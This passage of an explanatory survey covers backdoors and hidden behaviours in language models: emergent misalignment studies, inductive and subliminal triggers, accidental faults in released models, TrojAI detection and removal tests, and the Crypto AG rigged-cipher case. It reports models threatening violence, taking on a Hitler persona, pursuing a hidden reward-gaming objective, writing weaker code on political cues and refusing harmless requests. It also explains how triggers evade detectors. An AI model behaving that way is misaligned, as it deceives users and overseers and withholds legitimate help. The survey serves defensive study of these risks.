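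How often the original model misbehaved depends on the questions and the setting. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the well-known figure of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The 20% rate rose to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. In one case from the 2025 study, called Evil Numbers, misalignment appeared only when the prompt contained cues from the training data.

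Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. To separate emergent misalignment from the general damage that fine-tuning can do, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. One prompt asked the models to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed them. The secure-code copy of one model wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the insecure-code copy described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

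The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but among the open models only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Most of the damage came late in training. After 8 of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task, and its answers were not yet measurably worse than those of the copy trained on secure code. Across the runs with the effect, models stopped at the last safe point kept an average of 93% of what they had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early.

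That may be too optimistic. A developer has to test for misalignment to know when to stop training, and Dubiński and colleagues' models passed the standard tests. Under Schreiber and Goldstein's adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek model did about as well as its secure-code copy, but the early-stopped Qwen model behaved like the fully trained one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that was better aligned at the same or lower training loss. Both results could be right, since training loss can keep falling after a model has learned most of a task.

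### Triggers inferred from the data

When only some of the training examples are bad, a model may learn to confine the bad behaviour to one subject. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless recipes without fish. They then asked it pairs of questions unrelated to recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip. It also gave none when asked how to make money quickly, but 4.3% were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry. The training data contained only recipes, so the model had by itself extended the trigger from fish dishes to fishing and maritime topics, and the bad behaviour from poisonous recipes to other misaligned answers.

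Fine-tuning can introduce a hidden flaw even when a reviewer would find little to object to in any single training example. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, in which they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. They mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples, and only the 90 asked for the answer in a particular format. The fine-tuned model normally called itself ChatGPT, but when a prompt asked for that format, it could take on Hitler's identity and give misaligned answers on other subjects.

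Dubiński and colleagues used this dataset to test inoculation prompting, a remedy in which developers add an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name in the special format. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona mostly disappeared without the instruction but appeared almost every time with it, so the instruction had become a second trigger. Some models also adopted the persona when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

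Another inoculation instruction worked better, so the result may depend heavily on the wording. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their own reinforcement learning. Their models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues found that each of these conditions weakened the leftover triggers in most of their tests.

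### Subliminal learning

A reviewer can at least see that the 90 answers are about a person's life, whereas in subliminal learning the training data has no visible connection with what the model learns from it. In a 2025 paper describing the effect, Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes came to prefer the same animal.

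*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction about cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. If the student starts from the same weights, learning to pick those numbers shifts its activity in the same direction. In a different model, that direction doesn't have the same meaning, so the trait shouldn't transfer.

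The researchers tested this with two models from different developers, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. The table shows how often each named the animal as its favourite, before and after training on the other model's numbers.

| Animal | Qwen before | Qwen after | OLMo before | OLMo after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

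Most of the rates fell, and the largest rise was 1.3 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the traits did not transfer between the two models.

Attempts to repeat the original experiment have mostly succeeded. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the main finding, but the strength of the effect varied with the trait and the task, and some models didn't show it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Outsiders can't easily check this for the GPT models in the original study, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

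Skills and backdoors can pass this way, as well as preferences for animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on unrelated text from a teacher that was good at the task. Adding the best single direction to the model's internal activity raised accuracy to only 48.8%, so the steering explanation may be incomplete. The researchers also transferred a backdoor that involved names and French, using number sequences that contained neither. The students never did as well as their teachers.

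In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model with a certain trait scored a student model's answers. The student saw nothing the scoring model wrote, but in one case it still acquired the trait. The researchers could not establish a transfer in the paper's other combinations of traits and models.

Developers often train models on the output of earlier ones, so a flaw could spread from one version to the next even if they remove every visible example of it. The risk seems greatest when both versions start from the same weights.

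### From chosen data to real accidents

The experimenters chose the data in all these studies. No developer would deliberately build a training set where every answer is insecure code, or where the recipes are poisonous exactly when they contain fish. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce a hidden behaviour without any example of it, but they can't show how often this happens by accident. Real data probably contains fewer bad examples, mixed in with many good ones. Mixing in good examples makes misbehaviour rarer overall, but in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments it also made the remaining misbehaviour hard to find.

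Models that companies have released provide better evidence about accidental flaws. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that models learn accidental differences between the collections. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the question had triggered a habit of correcting people.

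Murray and colleagues found such cases with an automatic search. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, such as a topic or a style of wording, and another model scores the responses for a chosen fault. The search then favours the features that appeared in the worst cases and repeats the process. The table shows the share of the 75 final prompts in each search that produced a clear fault.

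| Model | Needless code | Wrongly correcting the user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 85% | 97% |

These figures measure how well the search succeeded, and the faults would be far rarer in ordinary use. But when Murray and colleagues rephrased each of the best prompts 20 times and sampled 100 responses to every version, the average failure rate for most faults was still in the tens of percent.

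Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers released all its training data, so Murray and colleagues could trace many of its faults to simple patterns in the data that had gone unnoticed. Nobody outside the companies that made the other models in the table can do the same for those models.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive subjects

An accidental trigger could also make a model's work less secure. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a possible case in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 with public weights. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran the model on its own computers to exclude any filters in DeepSeek's app. It paired each of 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and ran each pairing five times.

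When the prompt included no such description, 19% of the code had serious vulnerabilities. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. It also reports that the code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its private reasoning.

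The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Each description had 250 responses. If the 19% also comes from 250, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points, so the gap is about 2.2 standard errors. Among 120 comparisons, chance would produce one or two increases of that size. If the increases cluster on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, as CrowdStrike says, chance is a less likely explanation, but the company gives few of the individual rates.

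The scoring adds some uncertainty. A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and its judgments matched a human's 91% of the time on a sample of 85 responses. Its mistakes would exaggerate the gap only if they were more common for code that mentions these subjects, and CrowdStrike doesn't report checking whether they were.

CrowdStrike sells security products and ends its article by inviting readers to try them, so it benefits if customers worry about AI coding tools. But it says it can't determine the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content may have given certain names negative associations, which affected the code, much as in emergent misalignment.

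Uren (2025) discusses the finding in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* but did not repeat the tests. No independent replication appears to have been published, although anyone with enough computing power could attempt one using the public weights.

### Inferring intent from behaviour

If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, DeepSeek intended the political restrictions but not the insecure code. A tester who sees only the code can't distinguish this unintended effect from sabotage, or from a pattern in the data that nobody knew about.

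The strength of a trigger is some evidence of whether it was planted. TrojAI's planted triggers almost always worked and the natural patches were less reliable, so a rise from 19% to 27% looks more like a side effect than a deliberate backdoor. But Zhan and colleagues' planted backdoors worked only 7% to 20% of the time after further training, and an attacker might prefer a weak effect because it is easier to deny. Accidental triggers can also be strong, as when the inoculation instruction brought out the Hitler persona almost every time.

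The form of the trigger may be more informative. One poisoned model that Reese and colleagues examined gave harmful answers after "CalatheaOrnata", a houseplant's botanical name written as one word. Ordinary data is unlikely to connect a houseplant with a harmful response, so a tester who found this trigger would have good reason to suspect an attacker. The meanings of "Tibet" and "fishing trip" could explain an accidental association. An attacker can choose words like these to avoid suspicion, so an ordinary trigger is weak evidence that no attacker was involved.

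Goldwasser and colleagues also note that anyone can exploit a natural weakness, while some planted ones work only for someone with a secret key. Finding that key in someone's possession would be strong evidence of intent, but testing the model wouldn't reveal the key. Training records could also help, by showing who added the examples behind a behaviour and why. But the records may not prove intent, because someone who had supplied the 90 answers about Wagner and the rest could say they were writing a biography quiz.

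## Blind tests of detecting and removing backdoors in models

A company that downloads a model usually has no training records and no list of possible triggers, so it needs a detector that works on the finished model. Researchers who test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves may tune it to those particular backdoors, even unintentionally. In a fairer test, an organiser plants backdoors in some of a large set of models and doesn't tell the detector's developers which.

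IARPA's TrojAI programme ran tests of this kind from 2020. Its organisers made 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them, according to Reese and colleagues.

### How TrojAI ran its rounds

In most rounds, the organisers split the models into three sets. They published the first set with labels for which models had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept the second set on computers at NIST, where teams couldn't see the models or inspect them by hand. Each team submitted a program, which NIST ran without an internet connection, and the program returned a probability that each model had a backdoor.

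Each team could submit a program about every 12 hours and so could still tune its detector by trying changes and watching the score. Such tuning leads to overfitting, in which a detector depends on peculiarities of the models used to develop it. The organisers checked for this with the third set, which was also hidden.

The first rounds used image classifiers. Later ones used text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The organisers published fewer labelled examples over time, from 1,000 models in the first round to 12 in a language-model round in April 2024. Only 194 of the 19,264 models were large language models, so most of the evidence is about much smaller networks.

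TrojAI's organisers tried to make every model accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an ordinary model. Otherwise a detector might mistake a badly trained model for a backdoored one. Models on public websites don't go through this selection, so false alarms may be more common among them. The organisers also left out backdoors that change a network's structure, because a buyer can compare the structure with a published one.

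### Scoring a detector

TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability the detector gave to the right answer, averaged over the models. A detector that assigns a 90% probability to a backdoor gets a penalty of 0.11 if the model has one and 2.30 if it doesn't. A detector that assigns 100% to the wrong answer gets an infinite penalty. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving detection.

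The programme later switched to the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each backdoored model with each clean one gives nine pairs. The backdoored model scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

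The ROC curve shows how many backdoored models a detector catches, and how many clean ones it wrongly flags, at each alarm threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three backdoored models and flags one clean model. A threshold of 0.35 catches all three and still flags only one clean model. A user can't use the AUC to choose a threshold.

### Why most alarms could be false

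Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The table shows the expected results of scanning 10,000 models.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 2, as in TrojAI | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 1.9% |

Both rows show the same detector with the same AUC. But when backdoors are rare, about 98% of the alarms are false, and someone has to investigate around 500 clean models to find nine or ten backdoored ones. Nobody knows how common backdoors are among public models.

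A second detector would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Of the 509 flagged models, it would flag about 9 backdoored and 25 clean ones, so about 27% of the models that both detectors flagged would be backdoored. In practice, detectors often make the same mistakes, as they did with the clean models that became candidates for natural Trojans.

### Weight analysis

In weight analysis, researchers look for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights without running the model. One method examines a classifier's last layer, which has a row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger works on every input, the row for the answer the attacker wants has to respond to a wider range of features than the other rows, so its weights tend to have a larger sum.

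For example, suppose the rows for six answers have sums of 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 4.0. A standard test for outliers divides the gap between the largest value and its neighbour by the whole range:

(4.0 − 2.3) / (4.0 − 1.9) ≈ 0.81

A value close to 1 means one row is very different from the rest. The test is quick, but it wouldn't suit a trigger that works only on stop signs.

Other versions calculate many statistics for each layer, such as the average, spread and extremes of its weights. Researchers then train a second classifier on these statistics to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Another team selected the most informative weights and trained a linear classifier directly on them. The table compares the AUC of both approaches with the best result from other methods, where Reese and colleagues give one.

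| Round and task | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best other method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image recognition | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12, malware in PDF files | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14, game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, game-playing agents | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
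| 17, malware in Android apps | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18, malicious network traffic | 0.72 | – | – |

Rounds 10 and 13 both tested object detectors, but the linear classifier's score fell from 0.96 in round 10 to 0.52 in round 13, close to guessing. Round 10 used one dataset and two network designs, while round 13 used several datasets and more designs. The number of labelled models was similar, at 144 and 121, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the drop. The classifier seems to have learned how a backdoor affects one narrow family of models.

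In round 18, the detector based on weight statistics had an AUC of 0.72 but a cross-entropy of 0.97. Assigning every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor would have given a better cross-entropy, 0.69. The detector ranked the models better than chance, but it sometimes assigned a high probability to the wrong answer, so a user couldn't have relied on its probabilities.

Weight analysis also depends on the model's starting point. If an attacker fine-tuned a well-known public model, an examiner can subtract the original weights and study only the changes, much as a chip examiner compares a chip with its design. Models trained from scratch are harder to compare because two networks can do the same thing with their units in a different order. Sorting the weights in each layer by size removes this difference. In a separate competition, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks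 that read digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for networks that read traffic signs. But sorting also discards the position of each weight, and for one design in TrojAI's round 11, where the models had a common starting point, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

Detecting backdoors from weight statistics got worse as models grew, even with the same data and type of trigger. The team suggests that a larger network can spread the change across more weights, so no single weight has to change much. They add that larger networks produce more statistics, so a classifier needs more examples to learn from them.

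The main practical obstacle is the need for labelled models. The TrojAI organisers gave each team dozens or hundreds of them, made in the same way as the hidden ones. A company that downloads one language model would have to make its own clean and backdoored copies and guess how an attacker might have planted a backdoor.

### Trigger inversion in image models

In trigger inversion, researchers search for an input that acts as a trigger by running the model repeatedly. For a classifier that reads traffic signs, they might start by assuming that the attacker's target answer is "speed limit" and paste a random patch onto a set of clean photographs. They then calculate how each pixel of the patch should change to make "speed limit" more likely, adjust the patch and repeat, while penalising large patches. They do the same for every other answer. A large enough patch can fool almost any model,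 so researchers suspect a backdoor when one answer needs a much smaller patch than the rest.

This search needs the weights, some clean inputs and a lot of computation. In round 10, teams had 10 minutes for each object detector, but several existing methods averaged 50 hours. The search has to consider which object the attacker wants the model to misread, what the model should report instead, and which of the many boxes the detector draws on the image to target. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts sped this up by trying all the boxes briefly and continuing only with the promising ones. Its method, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds per model. It had an AUC of 0.951 in round 10 and 0.926 in round 13, so it still worked well on the models where the linear weight classifier failed.

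ODSCAN searches only for polygon-shaped patches. The team argues that this suits object detectors because an attacker can stick a patch on a real object but can't easily alter a whole scene. A backdoor triggered by an ordinary object, like the hats described earlier, might escape this search. The team also found that a patch could work more than half the time on a clean model, while the trigger recovered from a backdoored model often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. It therefore also used the model's confidence to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

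The same team used a different method to reject false alarms in classifiers. Suppose a patch makes a model mistake Alex for Brian. If the patch changes the same internal features that normally distinguish the two men, such as the shape of the nose, it is probably exploiting a natural weakness. If it acts on other features, someone may have planted a backdoor. Adding this check to an existing detector raised its accuracy by 17% to 41%.

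Attackers who know how a detector works can design backdoors to evade it, and one TrojAI team did this with trigger inversion.

### Trigger inversion in language models

Inversion is harder for text because words, unlike pixel colours, can't be changed gradually. Researchers therefore start with a blend of every word in the vocabulary, adjust the proportions, and slowly force the blend towards a single word. PICCOLO, which uses such blends, had an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 text models and ranked first in rounds 6 and 7. It finds likely trigger words without trying to recover the exact trigger, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them.

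For large language models, the Purdue team searched for the payload instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "Michael! He is the best!" whenever a secret phrase appears. The training also teaches the model that each word of this sentence follows the one before. If a tester asks an ordinary question and starts the model's answer with "Michael", the model may complete the sentence even without the secret phrase. The team's method, BAIT, tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer to many ordinary questions. It flags the model if one first token leads to the same continuation with high probability whatever the question.

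BAIT had a perfect AUC of 1.00 in round 19, but the hidden set contained only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that catches 61% of backdoors would still have about a 5% chance of catching all six. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that BAIT works on such models but weak evidence that it would almost never miss a backdoor. On a larger set of 125 models, most of which BAIT's team had made itself, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of earlier methods.

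All the backdoors in round 19 used random sentences of 5 to 20 words as both triggers and payloads. A determined attacker would be more likely to want insecure code or a harmful command that varies with the task, which may leave no fixed sentence for BAIT to complete. This may explain why Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved security problem, and traditional detection obsolete for them, even though two teams had perfect scores in round 19.

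They also conclude that a detector that works on images often fails on language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each new kind of model. Detectors sometimes transferred much better within one kind of model. One detector for game-playing agents measured how each part of an agent's view affected its choices. It had an AUC of 0.99 in round 14 and, without any adjustment, 0.98 in round 16, where the game's surroundings were different.

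### People searching for a hidden objective

TrojAI required automatic detectors, but a company worried about a model could also ask experts to investigate it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes Anthropic's test of this approach. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, which gave it the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models even when this made its answers worse for users.

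Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and the three with access to its weights and training data found it. The fourth team did not find it. That team could only send the model questions and read its answers, which is all most customers can do.

This was harder to identify than a fixed sentence, because the teams had to explain a general pattern of behaviour. But the training data described the biases openly, and a team could find those descriptions by searching. Someone determined to plant a hidden flaw wouldn't hand them over. The objective also affected many ordinary answers, so the teams could find clues without a rare trigger. One model and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate.

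### Recovering triggers from memory

A language model often memorises unusual training text, and poisoned examples are unusual. One TrojAI team therefore looked for triggers by splitting text in two and comparing the probability of the second part after the first with its probability in general. Suppose a sentence has a 90% chance of appearing after one odd phrase but only a one-in-a-million chance otherwise. The natural logarithm of the ratio is ln(0.9 / 0.000001) ≈ 13.7. Ordinary sentences depend much less on the exact words before them. The other detector with a perfect AUC in round 19 was based on this idea, and the random sentences in that round suited it well.

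Later work also tries to recover unknown triggers from language models. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) cite a method by Bullwinkel and colleagues that recovers triggers or poisoned examples just by running the model. They note that triggers are still hard to detect if they vary between inputs or depend on a general feature of the text. If the trigger were a writing style, for example, there would be no single phrase to recover.

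### Probes and the need for known triggers

Before a model writes anything, its internal activity may show that a trigger is present. A linear probe is a simple classifier that calculates a weighted sum of this activity. Reese and colleagues report that linear probes on 40 models had a mean best score of 0.935, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.998 when the planted response immediately followed the trigger and 0.865 when it came later.

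The researchers trained the probes using triggers they already knew. The result therefore shows that the models' activity contains a clear sign of the trigger, but not that a buyer could find that sign without knowing what to look for.

Anthropic researchers proposed a probe that doesn't require knowing the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt it using 50 yes-or-no questions meant to contrast good behaviour with bad. When they tried two versions on six models with various backdoors, the average AUC for recognising triggered prompts ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. The TrojAI study used different models and backdoors, so the comparison is rough, but the gap suggests that knowing the trigger made the earlier task much easier.

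### Internal features that different backdoors share

If different backdoors change a model's activity in similar ways, a defender could study a known backdoor to learn how to recognise an unknown one. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, they gave the same triggered prompts to the backdoored model and its clean original, then listed the ten features that differed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

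The researchers then changed these features to see whether they affected behaviour. Another backdoor made the model give dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country. Suppressing one of the five features cut this behaviour by 81%, and amplifying a different one caused it in 78% of prompts that had no trigger. For a backdoor that the researchers had planted by editing the weights directly, suppressing the best single feature cut attack success by only 42%. An attacker could choose that method, so a defender can't assume that every backdoor uses these features.

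Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a detector on one backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. Its average AUC was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. This detector flags triggered prompts, not backdoored models, so it can give a warning only when the trigger arrives. If one request in a million contains the trigger, a monitor that flags 1% of ordinary requests will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each triggered request.

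A developer fine-tuning a model on data that may be poisoned can block the same features during training to make it harder for the model to build a backdoor from them. When Mahmoud and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, the success rate of a backdoor for harmful requests fell from 95% to 3%. In a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, the success rate of the country backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, but someone must first find the features using known triggers and a clean copy of the model.

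### How well removal worked in TrojAI

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor could treat every model as if it did. TrojAI tested this in its last year and scored the results by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

For example, if a treatment lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 60% to 54%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second factor, the fraction of accuracy kept, matters because it is easy to remove a backdoor by ruining the model.

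In the round for language models, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, roughly the score for halving an attack's success rate without harming the model. An entry named after the example code that NIST gave the teams scored 0.45, only slightly below the best specialised methods. Two teams' entries left the models scoring about 25% or less on MMLU, no better than guessing on a test with four choices per question.

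Removing a backdoor works better when someone has found its trigger. One TrojAI team retrained text classifiers using the triggers it had recovered from them, and the attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 5.8%.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and input filtering

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, compared several treatments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They planted backdoors that made the model obey harmful requests containing a random string or written in a Shakespearean style or a certain sentence structure. The table shows the attack success rate after each treatment and the lowest of the three general helpfulness scores, on a 0–10 scale.

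| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Lowest helpfulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.04 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.32 |
| Pruning | 74.8% | 91.9% | 70.7% | 5.03 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% | 4.84 |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.59 |
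| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.19 |

Pruning, which zeroed the smaller half of the weights added by fine-tuning, had little effect, as did rounding the weights. CROW and BEEAR are published defences for language models. BEEAR almost removed the random-string backdoor, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59.

A filter called ONION removes suspected triggers from the input and leaves the model unchanged. It uses a small language model to measure how predictable a sentence is with and without each word, then deletes words that make it much less predictable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested it on Llama-2-7B with backdoors that made the model abusive. When the trigger was the meaningless token "cf", ONION lowered the attack's success rate from 83.5% to 29.4%. When it was an ordinary sentence about watching a film, the rate fell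 only from 96.3% to 80.6%, because no single word was out of place. Most attackers who want to avoid attention would choose an ordinary sentence as the trigger.

### Installing a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

The dummy backdoor in the table is one the defender plants on purpose. Iwahana and colleagues first fine-tune the suspect model to obey harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic". They then fine-tune it to refuse the same requests with "BadMagic" still present. The second step removes the dummy backdoor and also most of the unknown one. Each step uses about 200 triggered examples.

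The method relies on the two backdoors working in similar ways inside the model. To check this, the researchers measured how each trigger changed the model's activity and scored how similar the directions of the changes were, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for different types. Some of this similarity may arise because all the triggers led to harmful answers.

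Before the researchers installed the dummy backdoor, the model with the random-string backdoor obeyed 33% of harmful requests with the word "BadMagic" and 5% without it. The model had learned to respond to strange strings in general as well as to its own trigger, so a tester who tried a few meaningless words might notice something wrong. The effect was much weaker for backdoors triggered by a style or sentence structure.

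Across three model families, the method lowered the attack success rate from 55–93% to 0–7%. Helpfulness fell by about a tenth in Mistral-7B but not noticeably in the Llama and Qwen models. Each rate comes from 99 test prompts, so a result of 0% could still reflect a true rate of about 3%.

The defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it obey harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest installing several dummy backdoors with different aims, but this would take more computation and might harm the model. They didn't test the defence against attackers who prepare for it.

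With Kim and Lee's method, the developer doesn't need to know the attacker's aim. During the original training, the developer adds four triggers of its own to 4% of the data, each paired with a string of random words. It then trains the model to prefer the normal answer on 128 clean examples, with and without these triggers. For the abusive backdoors, this lowered attack success to under 1% for all four types of attacker trigger in Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B, the share of instructions followed correctly was 1 to 6 percentage points lower than in the untreated backdoored model.

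The two studies seem to disagree about whether the known backdoor must have the same aim as the unknown one. Timing may explain part of this, since Kim and Lee's model learns both backdoors in the same training, which might lead it to handle them in the same way. Because the known backdoor has to be added during that training, their method can't help a customer who receives a finished model. Their attacker also poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than an outsider could usually manage. It isn't clear that a backdoor learned from a few hundred documents would merge with the developer's triggers as easily.

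### Whether complete removal is still unsolved

The newer success rates don't overturn Reese and colleagues' judgement that complete removal is unsolved. They look much better than TrojAI's best fidelity of 0.52, but they come from easier tests. TrojAI's teams didn't know the triggers or payloads in the hidden models. Iwahana and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, as did Kim and Lee, and Iwahana's defender also knew the attacker's aim.

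The researchers had the trigger, so they could also measure what remained of the backdoor. A defender who applies the same treatment to a downloaded model doesn't have the trigger, and can't tell whether the treatment worked or failed, or whether the model was clean all along.

A low success rate straight after treatment doesn't show that the backdoor has been removed either, because further training can bring back a suppressed backdoor, as happened after the pirate training described earlier. Testing a treated model after further fine-tuning would show whether the newer methods remove a backdoor or only suppress it.

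## Documented and disputed cases in real supply chains

The organisers of a blind test can check every answer because they know which models they altered, but nobody has a list of the altered products on sale. Evidence about those products comes from leaked documents, public admissions, engineers who took a product apart and, in one case, a half-second delay in a login. This evidence is conclusive in some cases, but in others it amounts to an accusation and a denial.

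### Crypto AG's cipher machines

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption devices to more than 120 countries. In *The intelligence coup of the century*, a Washington Post article, Miller (2020) reported that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018. Miller relied mainly on a 96-page internal CIA history and an oral history compiled by German intelligence officials.

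The weakness was in the design. An electronic cipher machine generates a stream of characters that look random and combines them with the message. In the mid-1960s an analyst at the US National Security Agency (NSA) realised that a designer could make the stream look endless although it repeated after a fairly short interval. Suppose a machine adds the same stretch of the stream, k, to two messages, m₁ and m₂. An eavesdropper who intercepts both results can subtract one from the other:

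c₁ − c₂ = (m₁ + k) − (m₂ + k) = m₁ − m₂

Combining two messages encrypted with the same keystream cancels the stream out, and codebreakers can often separate the two texts by guessing likely words. In 1967 Crypto AG began selling a model whose internal workings the NSA had designed entirely. The company made secure versions for friendly governments and rigged versions for everyone else.

These machines had no trigger, since they encrypted every message weakly from the first day. They stayed in use because customers couldn't detect the weakness. According to the German history, a rigged algorithm had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests", and the rigging had to look like a mistake if anyone found it.

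Two of Crypto's own engineers, Juerg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch, tested several devices and concluded that they could break one by comparing 100 encrypted characters with the original text. Another engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed the machines of a dissatisfied customer, Syria. Crypto's chief executive fired him in 1977, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Caflisch later designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it couldn't break. The company had built fifty machines with it before managers noticed, and it sold those to banks.

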